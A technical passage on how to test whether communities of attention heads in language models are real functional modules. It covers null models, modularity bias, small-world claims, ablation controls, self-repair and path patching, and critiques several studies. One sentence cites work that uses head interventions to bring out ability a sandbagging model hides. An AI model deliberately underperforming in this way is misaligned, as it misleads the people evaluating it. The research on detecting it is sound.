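| Shuffle the prompts separately for each head | Each head's own readouts | The heads co-vary |
| Shuffle only among prompts with the same template and similar length | The effects of template and length as well | The heads share something beyond these features |
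| Swap condition labels within prompt pairs | Everything the two conditions have in common | The task changes the co-variation |
| Rewire the links | Each head's number of links | The number of links per head does not explain the pattern |
| Generate random correlation matrices | The average and spread of the correlations | Correlations of this strength do not produce the pattern automatically |
| Use an untrained copy of the model | The architecture and the prompts | Training produced the pattern |

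Shuffling each head separately gives the easiest test to pass. In the six-head example with 200 prompts, even A and D, which share only prompt length, have a correlation of 0.36 and a $z$ of 5.3 against this null. All 15 links would probably remain significant after Bonferroni correction. In *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012) object to a similar null for time series because rejecting it supports any pattern of dependence, with or without groups.

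If the researcher shuffles only among prompts of equal length, every pair in the example keeps an average correlation of 0.36. Of the fifteen links, only the three of 0.72 among A, B and C now stand out. Each length band needs several prompts, because a prompt alone in its band cannot be shuffled and keeps its real pairing.

Rewiring changes the graph rather than the readouts. The researcher picks two links at random, say A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B if those links don't already exist, and repeats this thousands of times. Each head keeps the same number of links, but any groups gradually disappear. But measured correlations constrain one another, and rewiring doesn't preserve those constraints.

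One way to build a null model for correlation matrices is to make each head's readout a random mixture of the same hidden signals, choosing the number of signals so that the correlations vary as much as the measured ones. The resulting correlations have no built-in groups. The researcher drops weak links and runs the grouping algorithm on them exactly as on the measured correlations, then compares the results.

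### Why random graphs look modular

Modularity is the share of links that fall within the groups minus the share expected in a random graph. A random graph therefore scores about zero if the groups are chosen in advance, but it can score higher here because the algorithm chooses the groups after seeing the links.

Take 144 heads with 288 links placed at random. If a researcher splits the heads in half without looking at the links, the share of links within the halves typically differs from the expected share by about 0.03. There are about $10^{43}$ ways to divide 144 heads in two, however, and many more ways to divide them into several groups. The algorithm searches for the one that happens to fit best. For a random graph with $N$ nodes in which each pair has a link with probability $p$, Jörg Reichardt and Stefan Bornholdt estimated the highest modularity in 2006 as

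$$Q \approx 0.97 \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For 144 heads, this gives 0.48 with four links per head and 0.14 with 36, which is how many remain when a researcher keeps the strongest quarter of links. Sparse graphs therefore look more modular than dense ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a modularity of 0.283 for 133 heads of GPT-2, about what an unweighted random graph with 11 links per head would have. Whether 0.283 is high depends on how dense the GPT-2 graph is and how its weights are distributed.

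Dropping weak correlations can create further structure. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019) reports that complex networks appear even in a simple null model where all nodes are statistically identical, any correlations are local, and the data are normally distributed.

### Dead salmon in interpretability

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found significant activity in its brain because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests.

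*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that an analysis returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first demonstration applies BERT with random weights to 300 film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several components of the model's activations correlate significantly with whether a review is positive. Such a correction would probably leave none of them significant.

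The paper's other experiments show a problem that such a correction can't fix. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, on each layer of trained BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. The probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every trained layer, but the trained model wasn't statistically distinguishable from the random copies in any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. This is probably because much of the information is already in the words and survives random layers.

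The p-value for such a comparison is simple to calculate. If $T$ is the statistic of interest, such as a probe's accuracy or a graph's modularity, and the researcher has $B$ random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{real}}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach 0.048, and 100 to reach 0.0099.

Head communities should also be compared with those in an untrained model, since word type, length and position affect its heads too. Heads with small random weights attend almost evenly to all earlier tokens, so their output vectors probably all get shorter together as a text goes on. An untrained model could therefore have stronger links between heads than a trained one. The comparison should use the property the researcher's claim is about, such as the number of links between induction heads and previous-token heads, rather than overall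 link strength.

Other versions of the control remove less of the training. For example, the researchers tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places by keeping its trained token embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, falling to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the last layers they were clearly better than the random ones. Partly trained snapshots are another option, like those that showed the synergistic core emerging during training.

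*The Dead Salmons* calls ruling out such artefacts a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well, and a test against a null model cannot distinguish them. For example, the correlations of 0.5625 among A, B and C could come from a chain of influence or from three separate detectors, and either would pass a comparison with an untrained model.

### Whether the same groups return

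A group that depends on the particular prompts is unlikely to be a module. The basic check is to split the prompts in half, run the whole analysis on each half and compare the two sets of groups.

The adjusted Rand index measures their agreement. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the number of head pairs that fall in the same group in the first and second analysis, $n_{12}$ the number that do so in both, and $n$ the number of all pairs. Then

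$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{n_{12} - n_1 n_2 / n}{\tfrac12 (n_1 + n_2) - n_1 n_2 / n}$$

Suppose one half of the prompts gives the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the other half gives {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs of heads, 6 share a group in the first analysis, 7 in the second and 4 in both. The number expected in both by chance is $6 \times 7 / 15 = 2.8$, so the index is $(4 - 2.8)/(6.5 - 2.8) = 0.32$. Moving a single head is a large disagreement in such a small graph.

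As with held-out correlations, prompts from the same template should stay in the same half. Even then, groups based on prompt length or on layers will appear in both halves. To measure how much of the agreement is due to length, the researcher can shuffle activations among prompts of similar length within each half, separately for each head, and then group the heads again. If the shuffled halves agree almost as well as the real ones, the agreement is not evidence of a module.

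Finding the same groups in a different kind of text is a harder test than finding them in another sample of the same kind. A module that tracks names should appear in stories as well as in template sentences, provided both require tracking names. Repeating the analysis on paraphrases of the original text shows how much the groups change with wording alone.

Retraining the same architecture from a different random seed tests whether the groups recur in other models. But the head at a given position, such as 5.5, may be an induction head in one model and do something else in another, so the adjusted Rand index cannot compare the groups directly. One solution is to match heads across models by their readouts on the same prompts. The groups should then be compared on different prompts, because the best match among 144 candidates will look similar partly by luck. A simpler method is to classify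 heads by behaviour, such as their attention on repeated random tokens, and check whether the same classes share a group in every model. With either method, the number of independent observations is the number of trained models, however many heads each has.

### The small-world study

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that attention heads form small-world networks and that this organisation is associated with better reasoning. In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to be connected to each other, and only a few steps separate any two nodes. The idea comes from brain research that has linked small-world organisation to intelligence.

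Their graphs link the 25% of head pairs whose average query vectors co-vary most strongly. For a head with $d_i$ neighbours and $e_i$ links among those neighbours, the clustering coefficient is the share of possible links that exist:

$$C_i = \frac{2 e_i}{d_i (d_i - 1)}$$

Averaging over all heads gives $C$. Global efficiency, $E$, is the average of $1/\text{distance}$ over all pairs of heads, where distance is the smallest number of links between them. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by one link, $C$ is 0.78 and $E$ is 0.69. The small-world index compares both values with those of rewired graphs in which every head keeps its number of links:

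$$\mathrm{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

The researchers measured performance on abstract puzzles by the loss per token of the correct answer, where lower is better.

| Model | Loss, easiest level | Index, easiest level | Loss, next level | Index, next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
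| Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The model with the lower loss has the higher index in every comparison. The same is true of seven training snapshots of Pythia-6.9B. On the second level, its loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37 between steps 4,000 and 143,000, while the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19.

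This striking pattern has other possible explanations. The six models are also in order of size, apart from the tie between the two 8-billion-parameter models, so anything that grows with size would give nearly the same ranking. Anything that increases steadily during training would also rise as Pythia's loss fell. The index is noisy too. On the easiest level, the reported standard deviations over three runs range from 0.19 to 0.49, while neighbouring models in the table differ by only 0.02 to 0.27. Huang and colleagues chose the 25% density after trying several, because it gave consistent comparisons between model families. Results at the other densities would show how much the ranking depends on this choice.

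They then looked at which heads matter. They multiplied each head's output by a factor set to 1 and calculated how strongly the loss responds to a small change in that factor. They also grouped the heads with Louvain and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of its link weight that stays within its own community. The bridge score measures how evenly its link weight is spread over communities:

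$$\text{Bridge}_i = 1 - \sum_k \left( \frac{s_{i,k}}{s_i} \right)^2$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is head $i$'s link weight to community $k$, and $s_i$ is its total link weight. A head with all its links in one community scores 0, and a head with its link weight spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Core scores were above the median for 49.4% of the most important quarter and 23.8% of the rest. Both differences were highly significant, but the p-values probably overstate the evidence because heads in one model are not independent observations.

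According to the two percentages for core scores, only 30% of all heads are above the median, when one would expect about half. Either many heads have exactly the median score or the figures contain an error. Heads without links could also distort the comparison. The published formulas add a tiny constant to the total weight to avoid dividing by zero, which gives an unlinked head a bridge score of 1 and a core score of 0. If unimportant heads more often have no links, they will look like bridges between communities even though they are connected to nothing. Repeating the comparison among linked heads in the same layer would rule this out, along with the possibility that importance and bridge scores both vary with depth.

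### Pruning with the core and bridge scores

As a further test, Huang and colleagues used the scores to decide where to prune (set weights to zero to make a model smaller). They converted both scores to percentile ranks and gave higher priority to heads with a high bridge rank and a low core rank, removing more of their weights. They also averaged the priorities in each layer to decide how much to prune from that layer.

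Across six models, their method preserved text prediction better than the alternatives. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for Qwen3-8B after either SparseGPT or Wanda, two standard pruning methods, had removed 70% of its weights. FARMS and ATP are competing ways to divide the pruning between layers. The last two values in each column are the full method's perplexity plus the reported increases.

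| How the pruning was divided | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 30.05 | 71.10 |
| FARMS | 25.13 | 65.46 |
| ATP | 28.93 | 57.31 |
| Layer and head scores | 20.10 | 52.56 |
| Layer scores only | 30.31 | 58.29 |
| Head scores only | 40.07 | 97.55 |

The full method's perplexity was 20% lower than the best alternative's under SparseGPT. But head scores alone did worse than dividing the pruning equally. Layer scores alone did better than head scores in both columns, and Huang and colleagues agree that layer scores provide the main signal.

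Pruning is a weak test of the head communities because the layer scores determine how much to remove from a whole layer, including its MLP, which usually contains most of the weights and does not appear in the head graph. The layer scores could improve pruning by identifying which layers tolerate it, even if they contain no information about how heads work together. Adding the head scores to the layer scores does improve the result, which is better evidence that the head scores contain useful information. Shuffling the head scores within each layer and pruning again would show whether it matters which head has which score.

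The benefit did not depend on the puzzles used to build the graph. Graphs built from school mathematics, school science and MMLU questions reduced the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B from 70.70 to between 48.95 and 50.54. Different prompts would probably also give similar results if the scores mainly reflected differences between layers.

### Triangles that come from arithmetic

There is a more basic objection to calling these graphs small-world. A high clustering coefficient means many triangles, and correlations produce triangles by arithmetic. If head A correlates with B and B with C, the correlation between A and C cannot be lower than

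$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\, r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}$$

If the correlation between A and B and the correlation between B and C are both $\theta$, the correlation between A and C must be at least $2\theta^2 - 1$, as the blog post *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* (2018) explains. For example, if the first two correlations are 0.8, the third is at least 0.28. If A and C are related only through B, the third is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

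Hlinka and colleagues showed how much this matters with a simulated system of 100 units, in which each pair had a 10% chance of a direct connection. The connections were random, so the system had no small-world structure. They correlated the units' activity over 300 time steps and kept the strongest correlations, matching the number of true connections. Clustering rose from 0.11 in the true connections to 0.24 in the correlation graph, while the average path length hardly changed. Their version of the small-world index, which uses path length instead of efficiency, was 2.04. Calculating the correlations exactly, as if from unlimited data, did not remove the bias.

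Nor does rewiring solve the problem. When Hlinka and colleagues used rewired graphs that kept each unit's number of links, the bias became weaker but did not disappear. Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012), in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, reached a similar conclusion. They found that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random ones, and that null networks with the same built-in structure give more conservative estimates. (Partial correlation has the opposite bias, so graphs based on it need a different null.)

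A rough calculation suggests how large the effect could be for heads. Suppose every head's readout is a random mixture of 25 hidden signals, so there are no groups. The correlations then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the strongest quarter, those above about 0.135, count as links, two heads that are both linked to a third are linked to each other about 36% of the time, instead of 25%. Rewiring removes nearly all of this excess and leaves efficiency almost unchanged, so the small-world index is about 1.4. Four of the six models in the study have an index below 1.4 on the easiest level.

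The calculation uses ordinary correlations. The objection is weaker for canonical correlations, because head B can share one direction of its activity with A and a different one with C while A and C remain unrelated. Triangles are unavoidable only when the overlap is large. For example, if A and C each share 15 of B's 20 directions, they must have at least 10 in common. But the study's link weights grow with the number of directions a head keeps, so heads with varied queries could still form triangles.

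The objection also applies more to the claim that heads form a small-world network than to the trend across models. If the bias were the same for every model, it would not affect their order. Arithmetic alone also does not explain why the index is below 1 in Llama-3.2-1B and in six of the seven Pythia snapshots. However, Hlinka and colleagues found that the bias depends heavily on the density of the connections and the distribution of their strengths, and both may well differ between models. Huang and colleagues cite *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters* for their rewiring procedure. That study, which compared brain networks in healthy people and leukaemia survivors, concluded that graphs with randomised links are a poor benchmark for correlation networks, and that the choice of null even changed the differences between the two groups.

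The trend therefore needs testing against a null made for the study's own similarity measure, with the same number of heads and retained directions as each model. Adding Pythia's untrained snapshot would help, since the earliest snapshot in the study had already been trained on 8 billion tokens. It would also help to avoid the cutoff, which *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes as probably the most common way to build such graphs, but one with several problems. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* offers measures that work directly on the correlations, so the result would no longer depend on keeping exactly a quarter of the links.

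## Testing by intervention whether a group works together

Once a community of heads has recurred on new prompts and proved stronger than its null models predict, a researcher can test whether it is a functional module. The test is to guess what the community does, remove it from the running model and check whether that particular ability gets worse. A drop in that ability isn't quite enough evidence, because heads can matter for the same task without working together.

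### Naming the group's likely function

Researchers can guess what a community of heads does by reading the inputs on which the heads are most active. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for single heads and gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool lists the texts on which a head attends most sharply and shows where the head attends. Researchers can also type in new sentences to test a guess. For a community, one could rescale each head's readout to the same variance, average the readouts, and read the prompts with the highest averages.

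These prompts should come from general text, because task prompts can suggest too narrow a function. Earlier work had linked one head to choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked at general text, none of the head's strongest examples contained such a question. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to mention again.

Some heads also have several unrelated functions. One head, known for measuring the length of a line, also attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of years such as 1776. A community might include this head for only one of these behaviours, but ablating it removes all three.

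A good guess about a head's function predicts what the head does on new sentences. Luger and colleagues suspected that, in another head, a country's name attends to places outside that country. They generated 185 sentences that each listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But many of the head's ordinary examples did not fit this rule, so it describes only part of the head's function.

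### What to put in place of a head's output

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, and resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another prompt chosen at random.

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero ablation typically changes it by about 10, mean ablation by 1 and resampled ablation by 1.4. Nearly all of the change from zero ablation comes from removing the constant mean. The mean contains no information about the prompt, but later layers may rely on it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses mean ablation for this reason.

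The mean can also be an output that the head never produces, such as 0 for a head that writes either 10 or −10. Resampling avoids this problem, but it supplies wrong information instead of none, so some of the damage may come from misleading the later layers. The researcher must also decide whether all the heads in a group take their replacement outputs from the same prompt. Three name movers that share a prompt would all promote the same wrong name, which would probably do more damage than the three different names they would promote with separate prompts. An effect is most convincing when it appears with every kind of replacement.

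### Control groups and specificity

Removing any 20 heads is likely to do some damage, so the researcher needs control sets of the same size. Each control set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, which was not true of the random sets in the synergistic-core study. The control heads should also have about as many links in the head graph as the community's heads, because well-connected heads may matter more however the heads are grouped.

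Ablating a community should also reduce accuracy on its own task more than on other tasks. The researcher has to test the control sets on every task too, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Suppose ablating a community lowers arithmetic accuracy by 30 points and reading accuracy by 5. If ablating the control sets lowers them by 25 and 4 points, the larger drop in arithmetic doesn't show that the community is specific to it.

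Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set attention heads to zero in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing as few as five heads reduced performance on the target ability by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. They chose the mathematics heads using 100 school problems, and removing these heads also greatly reduced accuracy on a separate arithmetic test. Some other heads, which they call universal, affected many tasks. A community made up mostly of universal heads could therefore have a large effect without being a module for any one task.

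### Ablating communities found by co-activation

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ran an ablation test of this kind on communities of co-active heads. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. The method was as follows:

1. Record each head's largest attention weight at one position in each of 2,000 texts.
2. Mark the head as high or low on each text relative to its own median, so that every head is high on half of the texts.
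3. Predict each head's marks from those of all the other heads with logistic regression, and use the coefficients as link weights. Like partial correlation, this measures what two heads share beyond what the others explain.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the absolute link weights.
5. Set the outputs of one community to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

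Xu used labels for the heads to choose a community, although the clustering itself did not use them. Xu picked the number of clusters that best matched known types of head, such as previous-token heads, and favoured communities whose labelled heads were mostly of one type.

The table shows how much the loss changed. The synthetic texts test whether the model can continue a repeated pattern.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss, community | Change in loss, controls |
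|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, selected natural texts | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

Xu counts the four results for OLMo and Pythia as passes, one of them weak, and the OLMoE result as a failure. The passes on synthetic text are less convincing than they look. Before ablation, OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time, and its loss was 9.47, not far below the 10.8 of a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens. Ablation raised the loss to 11.33. Since OLMo could barely do the task before ablation, the test can't show much about which heads do it.

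Five controls are also very few. Even if the community does more damage than all of them, the p-value from ranking is 1/6, or about 0.17. In the OLMo synthetic test, the community's damage was 1.83 standard deviations above the controls' average. If the damage from random sets is roughly Gaussian, this gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.085 after adjusting for the small number of controls.

On natural text, removing the OLMo community cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% and raised the loss by 36 standard deviations more than in the controls. Xu points out that this last figure is so large partly because the controls varied little. A more serious problem is that the community lies entirely in the first two layers, while the controls seem to have come from the whole model, so removing other heads from the same two layers might have done similar damage.

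In Pythia, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 on natural text, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly reconstructed what the community had supplied. There is a simpler explanation. The loss on one prediction is

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. If the correct token's logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the change was therefore a general drop in the logits, and lowering every logit equally leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure of damage, but a logit difference like the one Wang and colleagues used is safer because a general drop cancels out. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the Pythia community matters.

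The OLMoE result shows that a statistically convincing community can fail an ablation test. On natural text as a whole, the clusters matched the known head types no better than chance. Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by which experts the model had used and found a clear match in one set, better than in any of ten random divisions. But removing the chosen community improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others. Only two of the 22 heads had a known type, so this was not a very promising community, and Xu acknowledges that replacing the heads' outputs with something less disruptive than zero might give a different result.

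Xu also used snapshots from training to test whether a typical attention pattern shows that heads are useful. Early in Pythia's training, the previous-token heads already attended sharply to the previous token, but removing them did no damage. In an early snapshot of OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy, although they did not yet attend to it. A name based on a community's attention pattern is therefore only a hypothesis about the community's function.

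Xu concludes that researchers can use co-activation to find candidate groups but need ablation to confirm them. The experiments support the need for ablation, but they do not establish that the four successful communities are modules, because Xu did not compare the damage across tasks or test how the heads' effects combine.

### A community found from the weights

*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which cites Xu's study, provides independent evidence because its links come only from the model's weights. Common drivers in the text can't create them. The strength of a link from an earlier head to a later one is

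$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes to the residual stream, $R$ is a matrix through which the later head reads from it, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible channels were unusually strong given how far apart their two heads were. These channels produced the five communities described earlier.

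The paper then tests the 30-head community that contains the five induction heads. Each prompt consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The intact model has a loss of 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, so having seen the tokens before reduces the loss by 12.40. Mean ablation of the community changes the two losses to 12.41 and 11.76, which eliminates 94.7% of that reduction.

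The table compares the share of copying lost in six models. The layer-matched controls have the same number of heads in each layer as the community, while the heads in the size-matched controls can come from any layer.

| Model | Heads in community | Community | Layer-matched controls | Size-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
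| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A value above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the first block. The result is very clear in GPT-2 small and medium. It is uninformative in GPT-Neo, where removing random heads also stopped most copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half the heads in many layers, so the layer-matched controls had to include 222 of the community's heads.

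The evidence for specificity is weaker. The steady loss on the first block is weak evidence against general damage, since random tokens are unpredictable anyway. On natural text, the loss of GPT-2 small rose by 0.51, although some of this increase could come from impaired copying. Only the community whose function was known in advance was ablated, so the other four remain untested. Comparing these communities with groups based on co-variation in the same model would show whether heads that vary together also have strong channels between them.

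### Why a large joint effect does not prove cooperation

Let $L(A)$ be the increase in loss over the intact model when a researcher ablates head A, and define $L(B)$ and $L(A \text{ and } B)$ similarly. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

$$I = L(A \text{ and } B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

These constructed examples show three possible arrangements:

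| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads cover for each other | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.45 | +0.23 |
| The heads are links of one chain | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| The heads contribute separately | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the heads are redundant, removing one has little effect because the other still performs most of the function. In a chain, B depends on A's output and the task depends on B's, so removing either head stops the computation. If the heads contribute separately, the effects of removing each one add up. The joint loss of 0.45 is the same for separate and redundant heads, so it can't distinguish between them.

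The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In GPT-2 small, removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of copying, removing the other 25 heads in the community destroyed 72.9%, and removing both groups destroyed 94.7%. The separate effects add up to 133.7%, but no more than 100% of copying can be lost, so the interaction on an additive scale had to be negative. It was −39.0 percentage points, which by itself would seem to indicate a chain. If separate effects multiply instead, removing both groups should leave 10.6% of copying (39.2% × 27.1%). It left only 5.3%, which suggests that the two groups compensate for each other.

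Splitting the same community differently gives a clearer answer. Removing previous-token head 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9% of copying, and removing the 24 heads that are neither 4.11 nor induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, which is 57.5 points more than the sum of the separate effects. If the effects multiplied, 84.9% of copying would have remained, but only 27.1% did. The interaction is positive on both the additive and multiplicative scales, so some of the 24 heads can probably take over for 4.11 when it is removed. A single community can therefore contain both chains and backups.

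Measuring every pair in a 30-head community takes 465 ablations, 30 of single heads and 435 of pairs. The researcher should compare these interactions with those of matched pairs from different communities, because removing two heads together may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects even if they don't cooperate. Pair ablations can still miss cooperation in larger groups. If any one of three heads is enough for a task, only removing all three hurts performance.

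### Self-repair after ablation

After an ablation, other parts of the model can change their output and restore some of what was lost. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and it explains why removing GPT-2 small's three name movers had so little effect. A small effect from ablating a community is therefore weak evidence that its heads don't work together.

Running the ablation twice shows how much later components compensate for it. In the first run, the researcher fixes the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the intact model. In the second, those components respond freely. If the logit difference falls by 2.0 in the first run and 0.3 in the second, later components have restored 1.7. The researcher can then find the later heads whose outputs changed most between the intact model and the second run, and ablate them together with the community.

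Rescaling can make up for some of the loss from removing a head, even without backup heads. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 in the direction of the correct answer, half of it from head A, and an unrelated component of 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so after rescaling to length 1, the answer component is 0.6. Without head A, the components are 3 and 8 and the length is about 8.5, so the answer component is 0.35 after rescaling. It would be 0.3 if the stream were still divided by 10, so rescaling has restored about a sixth of the loss.

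Backups may be more important in larger models. According to *The Communication Map*, removing the five strongest induction heads reduced copying by 60.8% in GPT-2 small but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-repair, but it does show that ablating only a few heads can be misleading.

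### Path patching between heads

Path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues used to trace their circuit, can also test whether one head's output changes another's activity. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change what head B receives from an earlier head A and leave everything else in B's input alone:

$$x_B' = x_B - o_A^{\text{original}} + o_A^{\text{changed}}$$

Here $x_B$ is the residual stream that B reads on the original prompt, and $o_A$ is A's output on the original or the changed prompt. The test has four steps:

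1. Run the model on both prompts and save A's outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the altered input to B.
3. Measure the change in B's attention and output.
4. Pass B's new output on to the rest of the model and measure the change in the answer.

A change in B's output shows that A directly affects B on this prompt, and a change in the answer shows that the effect matters for the task. This version excludes routes through other heads and MLPs. The researcher can include them by letting the layers between A and B recalculate their outputs.

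Altering only B's queries, keys or values shows which of them carries the effect. This test would suit an example from Luger and colleagues, in which one head, reading a text about a trip to Zambia, attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly irrelevant "a". An earlier head attends from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes information about Zambia at the "a", which the later head's keys pick up. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This supports their explanation, but changing the text affects many heads at once. Replacing only the earlier head's contribution to the later head's keys would test the link directly.

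*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies a coarser version to whole layers by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer. For communities, it is useful to compare pairs of heads within a community with pairs from the same two layers whose heads belong to different communities. If the heads in a community pass results to each other, the effects should be larger for pairs within the community.

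Path patching and interactions complement each other. Heads in a chain should show a path effect and usually a negative interaction. Heads in the same layer that compensate for each other show a positive interaction but no path effect. If two heads correlate strongly but show neither effect, they may only be responding to the same feature of the prompt.

### Finding task groups with masks and gates

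Researchers can also search directly for heads that affect a task, without using correlations. Han, Zeng and colleagues found in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that switching off selected heads can make a model perform a particular task without being instructed to. They use the term "functional pathways" for the groups of heads that a task relies on.

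Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1 and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then choose the gates that minimise

$$\text{loss}(G) - \lambda \sum_h \log \frac{G_h}{1 - G_h}$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates towards 1, and a negative one pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign. If a head's gate stays near 1 both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays near 0 both times, the head interferes. If it is near 1 with a positive $\lambda$ and near 0 with a negative one, the head is irrelevant. Most ablation studies look for heads that help, but interfering heads can be useful too. For example, Niyigaba and colleagues intervene on networks of heads to bring out ability that a sandbagging model hides.

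Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On syntax problems, only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads helped in all ten fits, but about 70% helped in at least one. They conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Such variation would be expected if many heads can substitute for each other, because a fit can keep either of two interchangeable heads. A single mask therefore shows one way to do the task, and a head missing from it may still belong to the module.

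To separate parts of a task, they fitted gates that made a model fail when it had to infer the task from examples but still succeed when it received an instruction. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy on the new task fell to zero with examples but usually stayed well above zero with instructions. The separation was less complete for turning singular words into plurals, where accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. When they instead fitted gates to make the model fail with instructions but succeed with examples, accuracy on the plural task fell to zero with instructions and only from 98% to 92% with examples.

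Bair and colleagues save computation by ablating random subsets of heads and fitting a sparse linear regression to the resulting accuracies. The regression estimates each head's effect with up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one at a time, but it assumes that the effects add up and treats interactions as noise. In the constructed examples, if each head is removed in half of the runs, independently of the other, the regression estimates effects of about 0.22 and 0.24 for the heads that cover for each other, and 0.20 for each head in the chain, so the estimates barely distinguish two opposite arrangements.

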